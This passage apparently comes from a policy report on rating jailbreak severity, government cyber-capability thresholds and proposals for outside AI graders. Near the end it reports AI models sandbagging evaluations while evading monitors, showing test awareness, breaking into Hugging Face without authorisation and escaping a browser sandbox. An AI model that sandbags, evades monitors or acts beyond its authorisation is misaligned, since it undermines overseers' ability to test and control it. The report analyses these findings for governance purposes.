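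The limits can't separate jailbreaks with the same capability gain, though. Suppose one technique works for unrelated kinds of attack but is very expensive to find and needs an expert to operate. It scores 2 for capability gain and 3, 0 and 0 on the other components. A second technique scores 2 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others. Both total 5 and have the same floor and ceiling. The Forum could tighten the limits until capability gain alone decided the rating, but then the other three components would have no purpose.

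Even when each flaw is scored accurately, the scores can miss the danger of combining them. SC Media's *Stop patching by score*, a commentary on CVSS, describes two flaws in Cisco equipment. One gave an outsider a privileged account on the device, and the other let anyone with such an account take complete control. The second flaw scored 7.2, which the commentary considers accurate, but the score did not reflect that the flaw completed the attack. Anthropic's discretion covers jailbreaks that combine in this way, provided the reviewer knows about both.

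Another option is to replace ranks with measurements. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for generative AI, combines the share of AI vendors a technique affects (weighted 25%), the share of models it affects (15%), the share of subjects it works on (30%) and the average quality of the results (30%). A technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95 out of 10.

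These shares are real quantities, so adding them is easier to defend, although the weights are still a choice. But the formula has no term for what an attacker gains. A technique that reliably extracted textbook material from every model on every subject would score 10. Capability gain is probably the hardest of the four axes to express as a share, and both drafts treat it as the most important.

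### How CVSS is computed

CVSS, the rating system for software flaws that both drafts take as their model, has faced the same criticism. In version 3.1, a rater picks from a few options, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and each option has a fixed number. For a flaw whose effects stay within the component that contains it, the main calculation is:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

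Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss or 0.56 for a high one. The other four numbers depend on the attacker's route, the complexity of the attack, the privileges the attacker needs, and whether the attack requires a user to do something. The score is zero if the impact is zero.

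If the flaw in the image library gives an intruder full control once a hospital clerk opens a file, all three losses are high and the impact is 5.87. The route counts as local (0.55), the complexity is low (0.77), the intruder needs no privileges (0.85), and the clerk has to act (0.62). Exploitability is therefore 1.83, and the score is 7.8, which is rated High.

Now suppose the same faulty code runs on the hospital's server, which automatically processes images that patients upload. The attack comes over the network (0.85) and no user has to do anything (0.85), so exploitability rises to 3.89 and the score to 9.8, or Critical.

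Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued in 2018 that nobody had justified this formula, either formally or with evidence. "Low" and "high" are ranks, but the formula replaces them with numbers such as 0.22 and 0.56 and calculates with these as if they were measurements. The researchers also objected that organisations used CVSS to measure risk, although its designers meant it to measure technical severity.

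It is reasonable to accept the formula without a deeper theory if its results match expert judgement, but the designers have to show that they do. The same applies to the jailbreak scales.

CVSS 4.0, which the industry body FIRST released in November 2023, largely took this route. Its designers sorted about 15 million combinations of options into 270 groups. They asked experts to compare representative combinations from the groups, used the answers to rank the groups, and then assigned scores. Smaller adjustments account for differences within a group. The score, which is still given as a decimal, now rests mainly on experts' comparisons of whole cases.

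Anthropic and the Forum could do this more easily. If every score is a whole number and all jailbreaks with zero capability gain count as one case, Anthropic's draft allows 109 combinations and the Forum's allows 193. Experts could rank those directly, without assuming that a point on one axis equals a point on another. The narrow and modest jailbreaks would then each get the level the experts thought right.

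### Severity and priority

Better scores would not prevent the misuse that the Software Engineering Institute described. Resilient Cyber notes that a CVSS score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to them. The separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy requires.

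The US cybersecurity agency CISA also replaced patching deadlines based on CVSS, in its directive BOD 26-04, with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC users answer a series of questions to arrive at an action instead of adding up points.

Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak ratings to have the same weakness, because a given technique is far more dangerous on a model with access to a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone.

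This objection is partly about a different danger from the one the two drafts grade. They grade the help that an attacker gets from a model, and an intruder who wants an exploit for a hospital's software can use that help wherever the model runs. The objection is stronger for a company that gives an AI agent access to its records. Such a company would have to combine the published level with what it knows about the agent's permissions. Resilient Cyber points out that most organisations never did the equivalent work with CVSS.

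### Would reviewers agree?

Two careful raters can also reach different CVSS scores for the image library. A rater who imagines a clerk opening a file would give it 7.8, while one who imagines an upload server would give it 9.8. Under official guidance, raters of a software library should assume a reasonable worst case, which favours the higher score, but they still have to decide what is reasonable.

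Studies suggest that such disagreements are common. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they applied some parts of the system inconsistently, even to widespread types of flaw. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute cited an earlier survey in which more than half of the respondents were not consistently accurate to within four points on the ten-point scale.

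The jailbreak scales have fewer options than CVSS, which should help, but several of them require broader judgements. For example, a rater deciding whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" an expert has to judge which expert to consider and how much faster counts as significant, whereas whether a flaw can be reached over a network, as CVSS requires raters to decide, is usually a matter of fact.

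Suppose two reviewers choose the same score on any one axis 80% of the time. If their disagreements are independent across axes, they will agree on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Their totals will match somewhat more often, because a higher score on one axis can offset a lower score on another. In those cases, the matching totals would hide a disagreement.

A developer can make such disagreements visible by publishing all four scores along with the level. CVSS already has a standard short line of text that records each choice the rater made. A developer could usually publish a similar line for a jailbreak, even when the technique has to stay secret.

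The Forum could use its planned trials of version 1.0 to measure how often reviewers agree. Several reviewers could score the same reports without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagreed about capability gain, the Forum would know to rewrite that definition before companies or governments began to rely on the ratings.

### Who should give the score

Random disagreement tends to average out over many jailbreaks, but bias does not. A developer has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own models low scores, since a high score could alarm customers or lead to another shutdown like the one in June. Resilient Cyber compares such developers to software vendors that keep their own vulnerability scoring systems, and expects the same doubts about credibility.

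The case for letting developers assign the severity scores is that they have the best evidence. A developer can run the model without its safeguards, repeat the technique hundreds of times and try the same tasks on its weaker models. An outsider with only a written report would have to guess at much of what these tests would show.

Researchers who report jailbreaks are not neutral either. They can gain money or reputation from a high rating, so letting them set the rating might reverse the bias rather than remove it.

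It would be better if the developer ran an agreed set of tests and someone with no stake in the product assigned the severity scores from the results. Several public and private bodies might take on that role.

Even if no outsider can rate every report, one could re-rate a sample. Suppose an outside reviewer's scores differ from the developer's on 20 jailbreaks, and the developer's score is lower on 15 of them. If neither side were biased, the developer's score would be lower on 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time. Such a result would justify a closer look, though it would not prove the developer dishonest, since the developer might have seen evidence that the reviewer lacked.

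Such checks need common definitions. Resilient Cyber thinks the worst outcome would be a separate scale for every developer and every regulator, as happened with software flaws before CVSS. The Forum's draft reduces that danger among its members, even if each still rates its own models.

### The argument for a moving baseline

Both drafts compare a jailbroken model with the tools available on the date of the assessment. The argument for this runs as follows:

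1. The harm from a jailbreak depends on what attackers gain from it.
2. Attackers gain nothing from help that is already available elsewhere.
3. A jailbreak that provides only such help therefore adds no harm and should score zero.

The first premise is reasonable for judging immediate harm, but a jailbreak is also evidence about the safeguards. A prompt that unlocks only easy work today may get past the same safeguards on a more capable model next year. The Forum's advice not to ignore a score of zero is fair, but a developer who follows it needs some other record of which safeguards have failed.

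The second premise is too strong, because help available elsewhere may cost more, take longer to use or make attackers more likely to be caught. Anthropic partly allows for this by counting savings in time, expertise and resources. A more accurate premise would be that attackers gain nothing from help they could get elsewhere just as cheaply, easily and safely.

A harder problem arises when two developers release equally capable models in the same week. Suppose both models can write exploits that no other tool can, both have safeguards against doing so, and somebody finds a jailbreak for each. The reviewer of each jailbreak notes that attackers can get the same exploits by jailbreaking the other model, and so gives it a zero. The hypothetical numbers below show what goes wrong.

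| Jailbreaks still open | Hospitals attacked per month |
|---|---|
| Both | 10 |
| Only the first developer's | 10 |
| Only the second developer's | 10 |
| Neither | 2 |

Fixing either jailbreak alone prevents no attacks, so each score of zero is correct as long as the other jailbreak stays open. But fixing both prevents eight attacks a month. A reader who sees two zeros could wrongly conclude that there is nothing to fix, and the scale gives neither developer credit for fixing its jailbreak first.

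Reviewers could avoid this by leaving out of the baseline anything attackers can get only by jailbreaking another model. Each model would then count only for what it does with its safeguards working, and both jailbreaks would score high. Anthropic refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources" and to other "widely available models" but doesn't specify whether reviewers should consider them with or without safeguards, which one added sentence would clarify.

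Under this rule, a developer might hurry to fix a highly rated jailbreak while attackers switch to a rival's model. So the moving baseline is a poor guide to whether a jailbreak matters at all, though it still helps a busy team decide what to fix first.

The choice of rule matters because safeguards vary widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the estimated cost of bypassing them differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. If jailbroken models counted towards the baseline, the developer with the weakest safeguards could lower the ratings of jailbreaks of every other developer's models.

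### How soon a grade could expire

The second premise is most convincing for open-weight models. Anyone can download one and run it privately, so no provider can monitor its use. Users can often remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people already have. Once a released model has an ability, that ability therefore stays in the baseline for good.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and then ran the models on its simulated networks.

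| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Type of test | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Corporate network range | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months |

Suppose a jailbreak unlocks everything the strongest closed model can do, and a reviewer rates it Critical on the day the model comes out. If the lag holds, an open-weight model will offer the same abilities 4 to 7 months later, and the rating should fall to zero. If researchers instead find the jailbreak three months after release, its high rating will last only 1 to 4 months.

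A grade could also expire for one kind of work before another. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the corporate network. A jailbreak that helps only with short, separate tasks might therefore lose its grade months before one that lets a model carry out a long attack. But AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

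Price strengthens the case for lowering the grade. A long run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An intruder who can get the same result from GLM-5.2 has little reason to pay more for a jailbroken closed model whose developer might notice him.

The lag may be longer for the newest models. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, supports this caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made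 no special effort to bring out their full ability.

When a grade expires, the danger to hospitals remains and may even be greater, because any intruder can now download for free what only a jailbreak used to provide. Somebody who saw a list of ratings fall from Critical to zero could easily conclude that the danger had fallen too. Tom's Hardware similarly says of the Forum's draft that a zero in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a zero in 2028.

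Each rating should therefore list the models and tools the reviewer used as the baseline, as well as its date. Reviewers would also have to repeat the comparison every few months, because with an annual review, a grade that expired after four months could stay in place for another eight. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. An estimated expiry date next to a high rating would give a hospital a rough idea of how long it has to patch its systems.

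## Government thresholds and proposals for an outside grader

Most of the grades described so far come from the company that makes the model. The US government has also set a threshold for dangerous cyber capability, but it keeps both the threshold and the tests behind it secret. In 2026, the leaders of several AI companies proposed other graders but disagreed about who should pay for the tests and who should have the power to stop a model.

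### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026, ten days before the directive that took Fable 5 offline. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

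A model that reaches a threshold in the classified tests becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both.

Under the framework, developers can:

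- ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may be much earlier than the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a maker of hospital software on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1. The government could have it from August 2, 60 days before the public release.

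An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who later defended the Fable 5 shutdown, called the cut a "game changer" because developers could fit the review into their other release preparations. He added that lawyers had told him the limit was in calendar days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*. A month is enough to run existing tests, but probably too short to build a new one for a model that passes them all, since AISI needed five months to build its hardest range.

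A company normally has to add safeguards when a model reaches a tier on the company's own scale, but the developer of a covered model is only invited to submit it for government review. Section 3 requires no safeguards and makes no provision for a model that alarms the officials who test it. A clause also bars using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but that clause limits only section 3. The Commerce Department relied on its separate export-control powers when it acted against Anthropic.

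The order's wording also leaves open whether the threshold stays fixed as models improve. Sacks said the framework was meant for models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for incremental versions of existing ones. Both Astra models solved that range, so a fixed threshold at that level would cover both. Under Sacks's reading, GPT-6.2 Astra might count as an incremental version of GPT-6 Astra, although it was much faster and cheaper. A developer that improved its models in small steps might then never have to offer another one for review.

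### What the government has disclosed

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it again, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI often tests American models before release, so such a restriction could affect much of the public evidence about them.

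The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to the top products of US developers. If so, it would not cover the Chinese open-weight models that trail the leaders by a few months.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organisations have early access to restricted models, with no published criteria for selecting them. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI's joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 has since become public, so any such instruction was either temporary or incomplete.

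The release of GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of how the government works with developers. OpenAI announced the model on June 26, before the framework existed, and at the government's request gave it only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

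That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, since OpenAI agreed and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. But when the rules are secret, a company has no good way to tell a request from a condition. The worry is shared by the liberal Center for American Progress and some libertarians. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

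### For and against a secret threshold

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. If developers had the tasks, they could train on them, and the scores would no longer measure general ability. The usual concern with benchmarks is that a developer will inflate its score, but a developer facing a danger threshold may want a low one. Suppose a rule covers any model that solves at least half of a set of tasks. A developer with the tasks could train its model to fail enough of them to score 49%, while keeping its skill at similar attacks.

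Some findings also need protection. If testers discover that a model can break into a particular make of router, publishing the result would show attackers where to look before the manufacturer has a patch. Semafor adds that early knowledge of a model's attack and defence capabilities could be strategically valuable to the government, which would want to keep it private anyway.

Keeping the definition of the threshold secret is harder to justify. De Mooy points to export controls, which have for decades included public limits on things such as encryption key length and computer performance. Companies could work out their obligations from those numbers while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants an unclassified statement of which kinds of capability make a model covered and what evidence the NSA requires, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether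 its model will face review.

Such a statement would help attackers very little. OpenAI and Meta already publish thresholds, such as taking over a protected company network without human help, and nobody can learn how to do it from those descriptions. A more specific threshold might be risky if it revealed which systems the NSA considers easiest to break into, but officials could leave that out.

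A public definition would not make designation fully predictable. If the pass mark were 20 tasks out of 40, a model with a true success rate of 45% would reach it by luck nearly a third of the time. But the developer would know that the model was close and could leave a month free in its schedule. The order partly substitutes for a public definition by letting developers ask about a model in advance, but each answer concerns one model and goes to one company.

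Governments have often used computing power as a public threshold because a developer knows it before training begins. De Mooy notes that the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and that the previous US federal threshold was 10²⁶. She regards these numbers as a way to choose which models to examine, but a poor definition of danger. A developer can stay just below the limit, and a little more training can change what a model can do. A public number could still work well as a first screen, with classified tests for the models that exceed it.

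Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. For example, if the NSA's testers set the token budget too low, they would underestimate what new models can do, and nobody outside the process could point this out.

The Federation's remedy keeps the details classified. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models, and the agencies would keep the final decision. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking.

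There is little reason to keep the review process or its outcomes secret. De Mooy asks for a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Reporting, for example, that officials had reviewed eight models in a median of 20 days and restricted one would not help an intruder, but it would show whether the government was keeping to the 30-day limit.

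Semafor explains the silence more modestly, suggesting that the science of testing is so young that there may be little to hide yet. If so, publishing the framework would do the government little harm. Currently, nobody outside the government can tell whether a covered frontier model is more or less capable than one OpenAI rates High, so the federal threshold can't serve as a reference point for anyone else's scale.

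### What binding law requires

The federal framework is voluntary for developers. The binding rules are in the European Union and some US states, and they mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, but the Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign it. The code requires signatories to assess risks including cyber offence and, normally, to bring in independent evaluators. But signatories define their own risk tiers, so two companies can both comply while setting different thresholds for dangerous cyber capability.

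Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists three US state laws that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes their approach as transparency, in which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Lawmakers can later use that evidence to write more precise rules. California's law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to hire any.

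A federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would add independent audits and security testing, according to De Mooy. Audits would make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but an auditor might still measure each company against that company's own thresholds. Comparing models from different companies requires a common standard and somebody to apply it.

### An industry-funded body

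On July 14 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or Finra, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The industry pays for Finra, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

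The new body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored high enough would be "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether it was open or closed. Its developer would share it for up to 30 days before release so that the body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, could test it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other areas. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them from developers. He therefore accepts the argument for secret tasks, but he proposes a much more open institution around them.

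The industry would provide most of the money, because testing on this scale needs expensive experts and computers. The leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

The most detailed criticism comes from two former government AI officials and a colleague. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare a body that depends on developers' fees to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Finra tries to limit such conflicts by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but those representatives can develop conflicts of their own.

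They would therefore let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders could pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Institutions such as RAND, which has long experience with classified research, would run the evaluations. Developers would also have to commit to several years of funding and access together, so that none could withdraw its models after a bad result. Adopting the Frontier Model Forum's definitions would be the simplest way to get a common standard quickly, but these conditions would rule it out because developers fund the Forum. A neutral body could still start from the Forum's drafts and test whether independent experts agree with them.

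Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who can see which information. The public would get ratings, each developer would get confidential findings on its own model, and only cleared officials would see the details of dangerous capabilities. A hospital could then learn that a model had a high cyber rating without learning how to misuse it. The grading body would still be a tempting target for foreign spies, since it would hold unreleased models from every leading developer.

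Hassabis's definition of the frontier has a drawback similar to the moving baseline problem. If the benchmarks keep getting harder, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra might no longer count as Frontier-class in 2028. A start-up could then release such a model without any review, even though it would be just as able to attack a hospital's unpatched systems. That may be acceptable if equally capable free models exist by then, but the body would need to check that they do before exempting anyone.

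Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary phase. TechCentral quotes him saying that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis plans to make the tests mandatory once they are reliable enough, but he sets no date and doesn't say who would judge their reliability. Congress would probably have to act, because an executive order can't by itself create a new licensing requirement.

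### A government power to block

In his June essay, Amodei says he wants the mandatory stage now, and he compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests supervised by the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of training compute for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block or reverse a release. Quartz (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that fines would depend on a company's global revenue.

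Amodei's plan would allow either a federal agency or private organisations under government inspection to do the testing, though commentators often describe it as a plan for a federal agency. A body like the one Hassabis proposed could in principle do the testing. In any case, the government would hold the power to block releases. Amodei would limit that power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. OpenAI had published a weaker plan eight days earlier, in which the evaluator can't block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

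His own company received the Fable 5 directive two days after the essay, and the directive can be used to argue for or against his proposal. Officials stopped a model without any new law, which suggests that the government already has a cruder form of the power he asked for. The directive also shows how much depends on the protections, since a legal power to block would be easier to use than export controls.

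Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), critics were likely to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own position.

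Whether queues would form depends mostly on the agency's capacity. An agency that could test two models at a time, for 30 days each, would finish about 24 a year. If developers submitted 30 a year, the wait would grow by roughly three months every year. Amodei's fixed compute threshold makes queues more likely, because more companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations as computing gets cheaper. But Sacks had welcomed a 30-day review as short enough not to delay releases, so his objection would be much weaker if the agency had enough staff to guarantee that limit.

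The comparison with China is harder to answer. American rules could keep a Chinese model off the US market, as Hassabis's plan would, but they could not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model abroad and using it to attack an American hospital. Blocking an American model would protect very little if an equally capable one could be downloaded, though it could still help if the American model were well ahead of any downloadable one.

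### Common limits on development

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limits would be based on "perplexity and other measurements". Pachocki did not propose a number or a starting date.

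Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word fragment, assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. The calculation uses only the probabilities it gave to the fragments that really followed:

Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here n is the number of fragments and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If a model gives four fragments the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

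This measure has advantages as a common threshold. It takes little compute, doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and doesn't require testers to let a model attack anything. Developers would have to use the same unpublished text and adjust for differences in how their models split words, but both problems seem manageable.

Perplexity is a poor measure of cyber danger, however. Two models could predict ordinary text equally well, and one of them could then be trained for months more on writing exploits. Their perplexity might barely differ, even though only one could break into a hospital. A better search tool or a larger token budget would also make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Pachocki's main concern was that AI might speed up its own development faster than researchers could learn to monitor it, and a general measure suits that concern better. His limits could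 therefore exist alongside cyber tiers but hardly replace them.

| | Executive order | Hassabis | Amodei | Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the rules | A secret cyber threshold | Scores on regularly updated benchmarks | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Perplexity and other measurements |
| Who tests it | Government agencies | An industry-funded body, with federal agencies and laboratories | An agency or authorised private testers | Not specified |
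| Who can stop it | Nobody, under section 3 | The body, once its tests become mandatory | The government | Developers, by mutual commitment |
| What would stop | Nothing | Deployment in the United States | Deployment, including after release | Further development |

A mutual commitment needs some way to detect cheating, because a developer that secretly crossed the limit would gain an advantage over those that kept to it. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal and suggested that developers agree on how to evaluate such models and test one another's safety cases for weaknesses. Rivals would have the skills and a strong incentive to find faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them, since a delay for one company helps the others.

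## Whether a tier can decide a release

Hassabis and Amodei would both let someone outside the company stop a dangerous model. Until a law gives an outsider that power, the developer normally decides whether to release a model, and its safety framework is supposed to guide the decision. The framework relies on promises that if a model can do X, the developer will have protection Y in place before releasing it.

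A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls these promises if-then commitments. Its author had helped develop the idea the year before. The developer also promises to delay the release, or even the model's further development, if the protection isn't ready. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what a developer should do if it does. Developers learn early which safeguards they will need, and regulators can see how the rules work before making them compulsory.

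For a tier to decide a release in this way, four things have to be true:

1. A developer can define the dangerous capability in advance.
2. Tests can detect it in time.
3. The developer can specify adequate safeguards.
4. The developer will wait until those safeguards are in place.

### Defining the danger in advance

A lasting threshold is hard to write because the field changes so quickly. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that what counts as an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice later. It also lists as an open question how much evidence a developer needs before concluding that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that wants to release a model could interpret a vague threshold in its own favour.

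A vague threshold can still work if the developer reads it cautiously, as OpenAI did with Astra. Part of the evidence in *Path to Astra* came from expert-led tests on two hardened systems. In a browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In an operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra found and used two zero-days during that test.

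The definition of Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not many. It gave Astra the higher grade anyway. The definition worked in this case only because OpenAI didn't take advantage of its vagueness.

A developer can also change what follows from a grade. Under OpenAI's original framework, as the Carnegie Endowment described it in 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. For Astra, the test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The newer rule may be no weaker in practice, but it is harder to check, because under the old one outsiders could ask for a second grade, given with the safeguards in place.

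### Detecting it in time

How early a model must be tested depends on the danger. Criminals can't misuse a model until they have access to it, so testing it before release is early enough. A model that acts without authorisation can do harm during training or testing, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI's tests of Astra came in time for misuse. OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day, almost four weeks before the release. For unauthorised actions, the result came later than it should have, because work with Astra was already under way inside the company. OpenAI had to pause the parts of that work that did not meet its new security rules.

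A developer can allow for this by acting at a warning level below the real threshold. Suppose it needs two months to build safeguards, and the models' time horizon on cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February. It would have to start building them when the horizon reaches about three-quarters of the dangerous length (2^(−2/4.7) ≈ 0.74). The Forum notes that several frameworks already use lower tiers to trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable.

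But this assumes ability grows smoothly, while developers test separate models whose abilities can differ widely. GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's hardest range after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed it, and no model OpenAI released between the two could have triggered a warning.

Models that recognise tests are a further problem. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, so the result shows that it can do this but is little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

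Treating a model as dangerous whenever tests can't rule that out largely solves this problem for the tier. A model in the highest tier can't get a lower one by failing a hacking test. However, OpenAI also uses tests to judge whether Astra stays within its instructions, and it counts that good behaviour among the protections that justify the release. A model that behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested would pass those tests too, so the precaution doesn't make the judgement about safeguards reliable.

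### Specifying adequate safeguards

The main example in the Carnegie Endowment's primer concerns advice on chemical and biological weapons. It sets a demanding standard, which is that even a determined person must reliably fail to get the dangerous help from the model. The primer gives two reasons a developer might not meet it. First, in 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without making it refuse nearly everything, and nobody could promise a solution by a given date. Second, anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can undo its training to refuse.

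Refusals alone fall far short of that standard. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an intruder tries ten independent jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, there is a 59% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

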